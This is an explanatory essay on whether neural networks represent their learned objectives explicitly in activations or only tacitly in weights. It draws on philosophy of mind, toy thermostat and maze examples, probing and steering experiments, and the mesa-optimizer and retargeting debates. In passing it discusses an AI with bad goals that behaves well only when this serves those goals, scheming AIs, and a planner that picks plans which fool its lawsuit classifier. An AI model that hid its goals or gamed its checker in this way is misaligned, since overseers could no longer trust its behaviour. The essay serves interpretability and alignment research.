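# Whether a neural network's learned objective appears as a feature in its activations

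## What it means for a network to represent its objective

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training. Its builders choose a design and a measure of success, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well. The trained network often behaves as though it had a goal. A game-playing network heads for the coin, and a coding assistant works through a list of steps until the job is done. Attributing a goal to a network can help predict its behaviour, but it doesn't show what inside the network, if anything, corresponds to that goal. The open question is whether a network that pursues a goal must represent it in its internal activity, in a form that a tool could find and read, or whether the pursuit can consist entirely in how the network's parts connect.

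Long before modern networks existed, philosophers disagreed about whether a system must represent a goal in order to have it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) sketches the two sides. In the tradition of John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett, one can say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room at some temperature, whatever its internal structure. Jerry Fodor held that a system has a goal only if it contains a representation of that goal.

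Whether a network represents its objective matters in practice to AI safety researchers, because a system's behaviour can be misleading about its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with bad goals could still behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals. If researchers could read the goals from the system's internals, they would have evidence besides its behaviour.

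An *explicit* representation is an identifiable internal state that stands for something and that the rest of the system uses in that role. A *tacit* representation is only a disposition to behave as if following a rule or goal, without a separate internal state that encodes it.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Training determines the network's *weights*, the numbers that stay the same for every input once training ends. They include the *biases*, which are constants the network adds at each layer. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output, so a different input produces different activations. A *hidden unit* is one slot in a layer between the input and the output. Many units apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into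 zero.

The activations of one layer are a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *feature* is a direction in that space that stands for something and plays a part in the computation. Researchers first looked for meaning in single units, and sometimes found it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, review work on image networks with units for recognisable visual concepts. But a concept may also be spread over many units, so researchers began to look for directions as well. A common tool is now the *dictionary*, a learned list of directions called *latents*. Adding up a few latents approximates any given activation. The best-known kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct activations at one place in the network. Hu and colleagues warn that the resulting features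 are not the only way to decompose the same activity.

A dictionary of this kind is learned from activations, so it may contain no feature for a goal that exists only in the network's weights.

### Four things that pass for "the objective"

Someone who looks inside a network for its goal can find any of four different things, which a maze experiment helps to distinguish. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere at test time, the mouse still navigated the mazes competently but went to the upper right corner.

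That network's *standing objective*, meaning what training has made it pursue across mazes, is to head for the corner. A network that had learned to seek cheese would have finding cheese as its standing objective. It would also have a *situational target*, the square where the cheese lies, which would change from maze to maze. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda for detecting the objectives of AI systems, defines an objective as the criterion by which an agent's internal machinery selects actions. It divides the information in that criterion in much the same way, into information about the current environment, which it calls "runtime information", and the rest. It conjectures that the runtime information will be easier to detect.

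A network can contain information about an objective without pursuing it. Researchers usually test for such information with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. In experiments for the same agenda, they used probes to predict the location of the cheese in three maze networks: one that pursued cheese, one that pursued the corner, and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes scored highest on the cheese-seeking network, as the agenda had predicted. But one type of probe also beat its baseline on the random network, which pursues nothing. This is probably because the layers pass along a transformed copy of the input image, which includes the cheese.

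Philosophers distinguish belief-like states, which are supposed to match the world, from desire-like states, which the world is supposed to match. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that representations drive some of what language models do, but restricts the argument to belief-like representations. Even a fully convincing case that a model represents cheese in this sense would therefore leave open whether the model seeks cheese.

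That leaves the evaluation of options, which is closer to wanting but still falls short of a goal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluative representations, which concern how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, from descriptive ones. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They had the language model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score each task, and found a direction in the activations that predicts the scores. They then added this direction to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, the model picked the first task from about 1% to about 99% of the time.

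Then they prompted the model to play an evil character, and harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along the same direction, the reverse of the usual ranking. The direction seems to represent how the model rates a task, while the criteria for that rating come from elsewhere, in this case partly from the prompt.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a comparable direction for progress. They generated conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt, then took the difference between activations before and after an attempt satisfies the rule. In Qwen3-8B, pushing activations toward the low end of this direction made the model backtrack more on competition mathematics problems, and pushing them toward the high end made it backtrack less. The direction also separated correct code from scrambled code. A single direction that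 applies to guessing games, mathematics and programming can hardly describe what the model is trying to do in each.

### A thermostat with its target in the biases

A thermostat small enough to work by hand shows how a system can have a target that no activation carries. Suppose its job is to hold a room at 20 degrees. The only input is the room's temperature, T, and there are two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(20 − T)

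h₂ = ReLU(T − 20)

The heater comes on if h₁ is at least as large as h₂; otherwise the air conditioning does. At 18 degrees, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the heater comes on. At 23 degrees, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

The target temperature, 20, appears in this network's biases, as +20 and −20, but not in its activations, which are 18, 2 and 0 in the cold room and 23, 0 and 3 in the warm one. The hidden units encode how far the room is from the target, which is all that the choice between heating and cooling requires. An observer could compute the target from the activations, because T + h₁ − h₂ equals 20 at every temperature, but the network never computes this sum.

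The thermostat's biases alone do not determine its target. Suppose we multiply every weight and bias in the first layer by 3, and every weight in the second layer by 1/3. The biases are now +60 and −60. At 18 degrees the hidden units give 6 and 0, the second layer shrinks the 6 back to 2, and the thermostat behaves exactly as before at every temperature. Any positive number would work in place of 3, so the biases can be any size while the target stays at 20. The rescaling does not change the ratio between the size of each hidden unit's bias and the size of its weight. That ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20, the temperature at which one unit switches off and the other switches on.

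*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial sorting tasks. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and the paper concludes that networks do not directly encode goals. That seems right about raw weights but too strong as a claim about networks in general. The weights determine everything a network does, so an observer who ran each network on new examples from both tasks should be able to see which task it had learned. The experiment shows that raw weights are a poor format for finding a goal.

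Adding a dial to the thermostat gives it a second input, S, which sets the target temperature. The hidden units become ReLU(S − T) and ReLU(T − S), with biases of zero, so the target is now an activation. In a room at 23 degrees, changing S from 20 to 25 switches the system from cooling to heating, and it regulates the room as competently as before. A system is *retargetable* if a small internal change can give it a different goal without making it less competent. Some safety proposals involve trying to retarget trained AI systems in the same way.

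| Version | Hidden units | Biases | Hidden activations at T = 18 | Where the target is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(20 − T), ReLU(T − 20) | +20, −20 | 2, 0 | biases |
| Rescaled | ReLU(60 − 3T), ReLU(3T − 60) | +60, −60 | 6, 0 | ratio of bias to weight |
| With dial at 20 | ReLU(S − T), ReLU(T − S) | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | the activation S |

In the thermostat with a dial, S holds the situational target, but no activation holds the standing objective, which is to bring the room to whatever temperature S gives. The wiring determines that objective. If the heater and the air conditioning were connected the other way round, the system would drive the room away from the temperature given by the same S.

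### A planner with its target in an evaluation function

The thermostat reacts to the present moment. One might expect a system that plans to contain something more like a written goal, so consider a program that moves a mouse through a maze containing a yellow star and a red gem. It goes through every sequence of moves up to some length, predicts where each would leave the mouse, scores the predicted outcome with an evaluation function, and carries out the sequence with the best score. The evaluation function is a small network that receives the coordinates of mouse, star and gem and computes

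V = −(|mouse x − star x| + |mouse y − star y|).

A plan that leaves the mouse at (3, 4) when the star is at (5, 1) scores −5. A plan that ends on the star scores 0, the maximum.

This program contains all four of the things distinguished earlier. The star's coordinates are the situational target, and they are activations. The gem's coordinates are also activations, but the function ignores them, so they are knowledge without pursuit. The score of −5 is an evaluation. The standing objective, to reach the star, lies in how the function combines its inputs, subtracting the star's position from the mouse's and leaving out the gem's, and no single weight or activation encodes it.

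An inspector could still recover the objective by searching for the inputs that the function rates highest. These are all the states in which the mouse and star share a square, regardless of where the gem is. In a real network, this search would be easier than the steps that must come before it: finding the evaluation function among everything else the network computes, establishing that its output is a rating of outcomes, and gaining control of its inputs.

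The planner can still be retargeted. Swapping the weights on the star's coordinates with those on the gem's makes it head for the gem without changing its model of the maze. Setting the first thermostat's biases to ±25 would likewise give it a new target, and it would still work. So being able to redirect a system does not by itself show that an activation holds its goal, because the edit may have been made to the parameters.

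### Three tests

Whether an activation represents a goal depends on what "represent" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares the word's meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest sense, any non-constant function of some data represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter senses require that the information be in a format the system could use, or that the system actually use it.

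Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the stricter idea into criteria for language networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the last condition directly: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." For goals, the criteria suggest testing whether an observer can decode the goal from the activations, whether changing the activations that carry it changes behaviour, and whether that change redirects the system to another goal without breaking it.

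Decoding is the easiest test to run and the weakest. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid. Their probes recovered a coarse map of the model's position and the goal's, along with plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes found. That is good evidence that the information is present, but a sufficiently powerful probe can recover a great deal. As a commenter on *High-level interpretability* observed, no activation contains more information about the cheese than the raw image does. A probe measures how accessible the information is to a decoder of its own kind. According to Baker and colleagues, neuroscientists often reserve "explicit" for information that one more simple processing step could extract. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of every object in view, but extracting it takes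 further stages of processing in the brain.

Information that a probe can decode from a network's activations may also have no effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, such replacements changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

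The second test, changing the activations and observing the effect, addresses the problem of inert information, but both null and positive results need careful interpretation. A null result can come from redundancy, since other parts of a network may compensate for a disabled one. A positive result shows that a part matters but not what it does, since damage also changes behaviour. For this reason, Hu and colleagues treat causal relevance and causal role as separate findings. In Yetman's example, someone who mops up spilled milk with a paper map of Toronto is using the map, but not as a map.

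The third test therefore requires a particular kind of change. If an activation represents where the mouse is going, then writing a false location into it should make the mouse navigate competently to that location. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, whose mouse sometimes runs to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Replacing these channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They then set just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high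 value, at a spot they chose in the maze. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

Editing the channels often drew the mouse to the chosen square, but it worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. On a measure of how readily the mouse takes the path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647, editing all eleven scored 0.695, and moving the actual cheese scored higher than both. The network evidently has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. It therefore passes the third test only in part, which may be the normal result for a network that nobody designed to have a single control for its objective.

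Sen Sharma and colleagues got a cleaner result from a language model. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming sub-tasks to complete in order, and examined its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. Using the combined output of 122 heads, they could get the model to describe its next sub-task in plain English. The description was right about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and more than 90% of the time three tokens before the sub-task's own code began. When they transplanted that output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ one, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. These results demonstrate decoding, causal effect and redirection, and the change of programming language makes it hard to argue that the heads were merely carrying the next few words. The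 representation was redundant here too. Blocking the 122 heads' access to the task left the model's performance largely intact, while blocking a broader set of 250 reduced it sharply.

The sub-task in this experiment is a situational target that comes from the prompt, and the heads repeatedly retrieve it from there as the model writes. When the researchers had the 250 heads read a different task list partway through, the model switched to the next item on that list about 94% of the time. The model's tendency to carry out whatever a list contains stayed the same, and the transplants did not test whether any activation represents this tendency.

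## The case that a learned objective is explicit and can be swapped

Some researchers expect a capable network to contain its standing objective in a form compact enough to find and replace. Their case rests on a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that perform well. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion its search uses is its *mesa-objective*.

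This definition concerns a system's internal mechanism. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and listed Dennett's approach among the alternatives. By this definition, a network could reach the cheese in every maze and still have no mesa-objective if it got there by reflex rather than by search.

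Every mesa-optimizer has an explicit objective by definition, so the argument depends on showing that training produces mesa-optimizers. *Searching for Search* points out that this is hard to settle while nobody can say which computations, beyond the textbook examples, count as search. The definition also doesn't require the objective to be an activation. The maze planner that scores outcomes by the mouse's distance from the star meets the definition, although its objective is in the weights of its evaluation function.

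### Why training might produce a search

Suppose training rewards a network for getting through one long, complicated maze. The network could store every turn, but a procedure for solving any maze would take much less space to describe. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so Hubinger and colleagues argue that it might produce the general procedure even if the network is trained on only one maze.

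They also offer a toy model of why varied tasks favour search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of those bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. The remaining bits go into ready-made responses, divided among the N situations. Each situation then benefits from a total of

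(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. To see how the balance shifts, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Ready-made bits per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

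Search adds almost nothing when there are ten situations, but the system relies on it entirely when there are a thousand. This result depends on assuming that situations share no useful responses and that a search routine is equally hard to build however many situations there are. Real tasks overlap a good deal, so each ready-made response covers more situations than it does in the model.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures against search. A limit on running time favours responses worked out in advance. Training improves a network by small steps, so it may never arrive at a search routine if a partial one is no use. Training also sets each of a network's weights directly, whereas evolution has to specify a brain through a much shorter string of DNA, so networks lack one source of pressure to compress. The compression argument therefore gives a reason to expect some search in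 networks with varied tasks, but it doesn't establish how much.

### Why the search might have a slot for goals

A network that performs search may still lack a separate goal that could be swapped. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes a "goal slot" from a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. Changing the goal in the slot would redirect the whole engine. Carlsmith regards it as a very open question whether real networks divide up this way.

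Compression favours separating the goal from the search routine if a network has to pursue many goals. Suppose a policy for one goal takes 1,000 numbers to describe, a general search routine takes 10,000, and specifying each goal for the routine takes 50. Separate policies for k goals take 1,000k numbers, while the routine with k goals takes 10,000 + 50k, which is shorter from the eleventh goal onward. A network with only one goal doesn't get this saving, and its goal could be built into every step of the search.

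A network that plans may need many goals even if training rewards only one, because planning creates subgoals. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed aligning AI systems by finding their internal search and changing its target. In the comments, he defended the idea that such a search exists by listing a colleague's jobs, such as shipping books internationally by Christmas, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and resolving neighbours' complaints at a party. Nobody has a built-in policy for each of these, so people must have a general ability to pursue whatever target they set themselves. A planner that breaks hard problems into smaller ones can use the same ability on each one.

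Such a planner has to store its subgoals in activations, because its weights are fixed and can't record a subgoal it has just generated. Some activation has to carry the subgoal from the part of the network that sets it to the part that plans for it, in a format the second part can use. A language model can instead write the subgoal down, but reading it back turns it into activations again. This is probably the best argument that situational targets have explicit representations.

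The case is much weaker for the standing objective, which never changes and so never needs to be passed around. Rohin Shah made a version of this point in an exchange with Wentworth, later excerpted in *Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on Retargeting the Search*. Some part of the system must decide where to aim the search. Shah asked, if researchers could replace that part with a fixed target without crippling the system, why wouldn't training already have done so, with something like reward as the target? Wentworth replied that he wanted to replace only the target of the "outermost call", the round of planning that starts all the others, and leave the system free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure, but still expected search to play a smaller part in real networks.

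If the network plans for its overall objective with the same planner it uses for subgoals, the planner must receive that objective in the same format, as an activation. This activation would have much the same value on every input, and a bias might supply it. But training could instead have produced a separate top level with the objective built into its weights, and the subgoal argument doesn't rule that out.

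### Goals as pointers to concepts

A planner predicts what will happen using its *world model*, which is what the network has learned about how its environment works. If the world model already includes a concept of cheese, the shortest way to specify the goal of reaching cheese is to refer to that concept, because a separate description of cheese would repeat information the network already has. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which a network learns about the training objective as a fact about the world and training then modifies the network's own objective to "point to" that information.

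Carlsmith considers a network with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion. Each concept can have its own 50-bit address, so pointing to any one of them as the goal might take only about 50 extra parameters. This assumes that the network already has machinery for looking up a concept by its address.

A pointer can also consist of wiring, as in the planner whose evaluation function uses the star's coordinates and ignores the gem's. So even if a researcher can find the concepts that make up a network's objective in its activations, the researcher may not be able to tell from those activations which concept the network optimizes for.

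### What the view predicts

Wentworth's proposal assumes that an AI system has an internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, and a general search whose target can be changed. Researchers would find both and point the search at the concept. In Wentworth's view, this would eliminate the *inner alignment problem*, which is how to make a network's own objective match the one its builders trained it on. Researchers would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

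*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes the target as whatever "parametrizes the search", meaning whatever determines where the search is currently heading. It should be compact compared with the machinery that acts on it, and upstream of the network's plans, so that changing it changes the plans but disrupting a plan does not change it. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma does not seem to be far enough upstream, since changing the character in the prompt could reverse its ratings.

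Most importantly, replacing the item should redirect the network without making it less competent. This test is most convincing when the researchers haven't worked out the right moves beforehand. An edit that makes a mouse turn left at one junction may only have changed its movements. If the mouse takes sensible routes to a new destination through mazes it has never seen, the edit has probably changed something its navigation depends on.

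### Goals as the smallest change to the weights

None of this requires the objective to be an activation. Wentworth's instructions let researchers either set the search's input state or rewire the search. An informal proposal from online discussion defines a goal as the smallest set of weights (including biases) whose change makes the network optimize for something meaningfully different without losing any ability.

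On this proposal, a network is more of an optimizer if redirecting it requires changing a smaller share of its parameters. A construction company will build a very different house if given different plans, and the rest of the company can stay the same. A ball rolling down a giant funnel also ends up in a particular place, but moving that place requires reshaping the whole funnel. A table of memorized responses is like the funnel, since a new goal would mean rewriting most of its entries.

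The first thermostat, with hidden units ReLU(20 − T) and ReLU(T − 20), scores well by this measure because changing a single parameter can move its target to 25 degrees. Raising the first bias from 20 to 30 makes both units output 5 at 25 degrees, so the system switches from heating to cooling there. Changing the second bias from −20 to −25 instead also works, because neither unit is active between 20 and 25 degrees and the system heats when the two units are equal. So does changing the weight on T, either from −1 to −0.6 in the first unit or from 1 to 0.8 in the second.

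So the smallest set contains one parameter, which can be any of four. The definition determines how much has to change, but not where the goal is. The target of 25 never needs to appear as an activation. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a similar result in a trained network. Probes found no goal information beyond what the agent observed, but copying between 0.01% and 1% of the weights from retrained versions redirected the agent.

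Counting parameters can also make a compact change look large. A layer whose weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million weights. Multiplying each number in one list of 1,000 by each number in another produces a grid of the same size, and adding that grid to the layer can change every weight, even though the two lists contain only 2,000 numbers. Researchers who looked for a small group of altered weights would miss this change, so "smallest" has to mean shortest to describe, in a language that suits the network. There is no agreed way to choose that language.

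The definition is also limited to goals that the weights fix. The thermostat with a dial can pursue a new temperature, and a language model can follow a new prompt, without any change to their parameters. Such goals need a matching test that measures how small a change to the activations redirects the system.

### Heuristics that serve only one goal

The main objection to retargeting is that an efficient search may have its goal built into all its parts. The chess program Stockfish combines search with rules of thumb for judging which moves are likely to win, and with tables of solved endgames. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* considered retargeting it to the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. The search would still run, but the tables would be useless and the rules of thumb would guide it badly. Building replacements would probably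 take a whole new learning process.

Shah also argued that a system that can carry out only 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in generating those plans, so changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little.

Wentworth answered that a planner can use general methods to generate its shortcuts. One method is to drop some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which routes to try first. This works for any start and any destination. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain methods like this, along with shortcuts that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

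That seems right for goals of the same kind. A mouse could use straight-line distance to reach the cheese, the corner or any other square. It doesn't work for the chess program, because collecting pawns takes different judgement from winning. A system may well be retargetable only within a family of goals. If so, an experiment that moves a target from one square to another shows much less than supporters of a swappable objective might hope, because the network had to handle that family of goals anyway.

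Millidge (2023) explains in *Orthogonality is expensive* why training would often not fully separate a system's objective from its world model and planner. A fully separated system can take on any goal, but it has to keep information that its current goal makes irrelevant, and it can't specialize. A network trained on one reward may never learn that extra information. For example, a mouse that has only ever needed to recognize stars may not have learned to recognize gems, and changing its objective won't teach it to. Millidge therefore treats full separation as one end of a range and expects capable systems to fall at different points along it.

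Others in the discussion of Wentworth's post replied that the most concerning systems are those that handle many new tasks, and that these must be toward the flexible end. People don't fit either side's view neatly. Carlsmith observes that a person can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first try, but that much of what people do comes from habit, impulse and trained intuition. He imagines an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to raise money for animal charities. The advocate would probably do the work less well than an equally able colleague who enjoys it, because the advocate's compassion affects how they handle the animals as well as what they want to achieve. It may not be possible to change the goals of a mind like that without also changing its abilities.

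### Objectives that are neither directions nor human concepts

Even an explicit, replaceable objective can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a small N, the system does roughly what the language model would have proposed anyway. With a very large N, it finds plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

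Belrose and Pope conclude that inner objectives may have little to do with the goals that best describe a system. I think their example does less damage to the explicit view than this conclusion suggests, because replacing the classifier would change which plans the system picks. But the example does show that labels can mislead. A researcher who found the classifier and called it "avoid lawsuits" would be describing what its builders trained it to measure, and would not foresee the endless cleaning.

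The classifier is also a function with many weights, and it need not correspond to any single direction in activation space. The same can be true of a much simpler objective, such as "reach the cheese unless a cat is near it", which requires two concepts and a rule for combining them. A network could represent cheese and cats as directions and implement the rule in its weights.

The concepts also don't have to be ones that people use. Wentworth expected that specifying a target would be more like writing in the system's internal language than choosing from a list of its concepts, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". *The pointer resolution problem* warns that a network may have only very fuzzy concepts corresponding to what we care about. A 50-bit address would then lead to something that works well enough as a goal in training but that no word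 describes accurately.

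## The case that a learned objective is only implicit

The standard example of a goal that shows in a system's behaviour but in none of its internal states comes from a chess program. Dennett (1978), in *A Cure for the Common Code?*, recalls a programmer's complaint about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program had explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

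In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that having a belief or desire means standing in a computational relation to a formula in an inner code. In his review of the book, Dennett accepted that brains might contain such formulas and that they need a good deal of structure to think, but he objected to inferring the formulas from behaviour. Even if hamsters made choices that fit the mathematics of probability, he saw no reason to expect anything in their brains that one could read as a formula of that mathematics. In the same way, a network whose behaviour fits an objective need not contain a statement of it.

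### How the queen could come out early

A chess program could explicitly represent the goal of bringing its queen out even if its code never mentions that goal. Cummins (1986) points out in *Inexplicit Information* that a program might have a general rule to deploy its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will construct the goal of deploying the queen, and an inspector could find that goal in its memory. Similarly, a neural network could construct a particular goal in its activations that isn't in its weights. Cummins therefore sets this case aside and asks how the queen could come out early if the program never constructs the goal.

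The order in which the program considers its options could produce this result. It might check its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest and move the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. This order should keep the queen at home, but the scoring favors aggressive moves because the programmer was thinking of the later stages of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the moves of its lesser pieces and gets to the queen much too soon. The ordering and the scoring each have a sensible purpose unrelated to early queen moves.

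The opponent may also be part of the explanation. If the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents can create positions in which only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that the goal is then really the opponent's. He compares the program to directions that consist only of left turns, right turns and counts of houses. The directions lead to a particular house, but the only way to work out its location is to follow them, either on the ground or on a map.

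Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, proposes that a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing about that outcome, and no internal state has the function of triggering the trait in order to achieve it. Some fungi strangle roundworms that rub against them, and Chandler would say that such a fungus tacitly desires to kill the worm. Chandler also applies this idea to the chess program, but it seems to fit the fungus better, because evolution favoured fungi that caught worms, whereas the program's early queen moves were a flaw, and in Cummins's versions they are a side effect.

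A neural network's training is the history that would give its traits their functions, but that history can be ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues' training mazes rewarded reaching the cheese and reaching the corner equally, so the history doesn't determine which of the two the network's behaviour was for.

### What Fodor conceded

In *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, Fodor (1987) replied to the chess example by conceding that a system need not represent the rules it runs on. For any machine that computes something by following a stored procedure, there is another that is wired to compute the same thing. He required explicit representation only for the contents of thoughts that take part in a mental process, a position he summed up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

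Fodor's test is whether consulting the rule is a step in the machine's operation. The chess program never consults a rule about the queen, so it doesn't need to represent one. But it computes over actual and possible board positions, so Fodor held that it must represent those explicitly.

This is a large concession when applied to learned objectives. A situational target, such as the square where the cheese lies, is like the position on the board, because the network's computations have to take it as input. A standing objective can be more like the rule about the queen. It may determine how the network gets from its representations of the maze to a move without being represented itself. So even Fodor's view, which is about as favourable to explicit representation as any in philosophy, allows a standing objective to be tacit as long as no step in the network's processing takes it as input.

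Fodor also denied that complying with a rule is enough evidence of representing it. The planets comply with Kepler's laws, but nobody thinks they represent those laws. A causal account in which a state with the rule as its content helps to produce the behaviour would justify the claim that a system represents the rule. Fodor and Dennett agree on this point, which counts against inferring an explicit objective from a network's behaviour.

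### Why some rules have to be tacit

Fodor also accepted a more general argument, which some readers find in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The argument concerns a machine that does nothing without consulting a written rule. It holds the statements "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the ground is wet", and a rule that permits it to conclude that the ground is wet. To apply the rule, it needs another rule about when and how to apply rules of that kind, then a rule for applying that one, and so on. The series ends only if at some point the machine makes the inference because of how it works, without consulting a rule. Fodor compared a computer whose principles were all merely written down, which would do nothing when switched on, to a blackboard with the principles on it.

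The same holds for goals. Suppose one of a network's activations stands for "reach the cheese". It can guide the network only if the rest of the network responds to it by moving toward cheese and not away from it. A second activation for "pursue whatever the first one represents" would not help, since something would have to act on that one too. So at least the disposition to act on a represented goal must lie in the weights, as it did in the wiring of the thermostat with a dial.

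Dennett developed the alternative in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982), an essay against the slogan "no computation without representation". It distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation, as Spitzer explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Someone who believes that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if they have never thought about it. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, it produces 4 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic. If it looked up its answers in a stored table instead, the table's entries would be explicit.

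An objective that exists only in a network's wiring would be tacit in Dennett's terms, not implicit, because it need not follow from anything the network represents.

Dennett admitted that he had explained "tacit" mainly by pointing to examples, and Chandler complains that the examples differ a good deal. Critics have also doubted that tacit representation is representation at all. The shape of a paper aeroplane suits the laws of aerodynamics, but it would be odd to say that the plane represents them. Spitzer replies that a calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of carrying it, which is enough for representation on one influential account. This dispute matters little to someone searching a network for its objective, because on either view there is no separate state to find.

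A tacit rule may still be written down somewhere the system can't access. When a chess program runs on an ordinary computer, its instructions are stored on the disk. Cummins points out that those instructions are information for the software that runs the program, while the program itself merely executes them. Similarly, engineers can read every number in a network's weight file, but the network can't read the file to determine its objective.

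### AlphaZero, bacteria and crickets

An online essay by an interpretability researcher applies Dennett's argument to neural networks. It challenges the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that features account for everything a network computes. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found that A leads to better positions on average. The reason for the choice is then the whole search, and it may not be stored at any one place in the system.

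This seems right about reasons, but we learn less from it about objectives. AlphaZero's search keeps a running estimate of how good each move is, so by the end the preference for A over B is explicit, as the essay partly acknowledges. The program also has the rules of chess, which determine who has won. And AlphaZero didn't learn to search, because programmers wrote that part. According to the essay, it would be fairly surprising to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model.

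Evolution offers a closer parallel to a learned objective, because natural selection shapes organisms somewhat as training shapes networks. According to the essay, many animals behave as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, roughly the number of descendants they leave. They do so through the combined effect of many separate behaviours, such as feeding, fleeing and mating. A bacterium pursues fitness fairly effectively without any internal state that stands for it. Someone who catalogued all its chemical signals might find one for sugar concentration but none for reproductive success.

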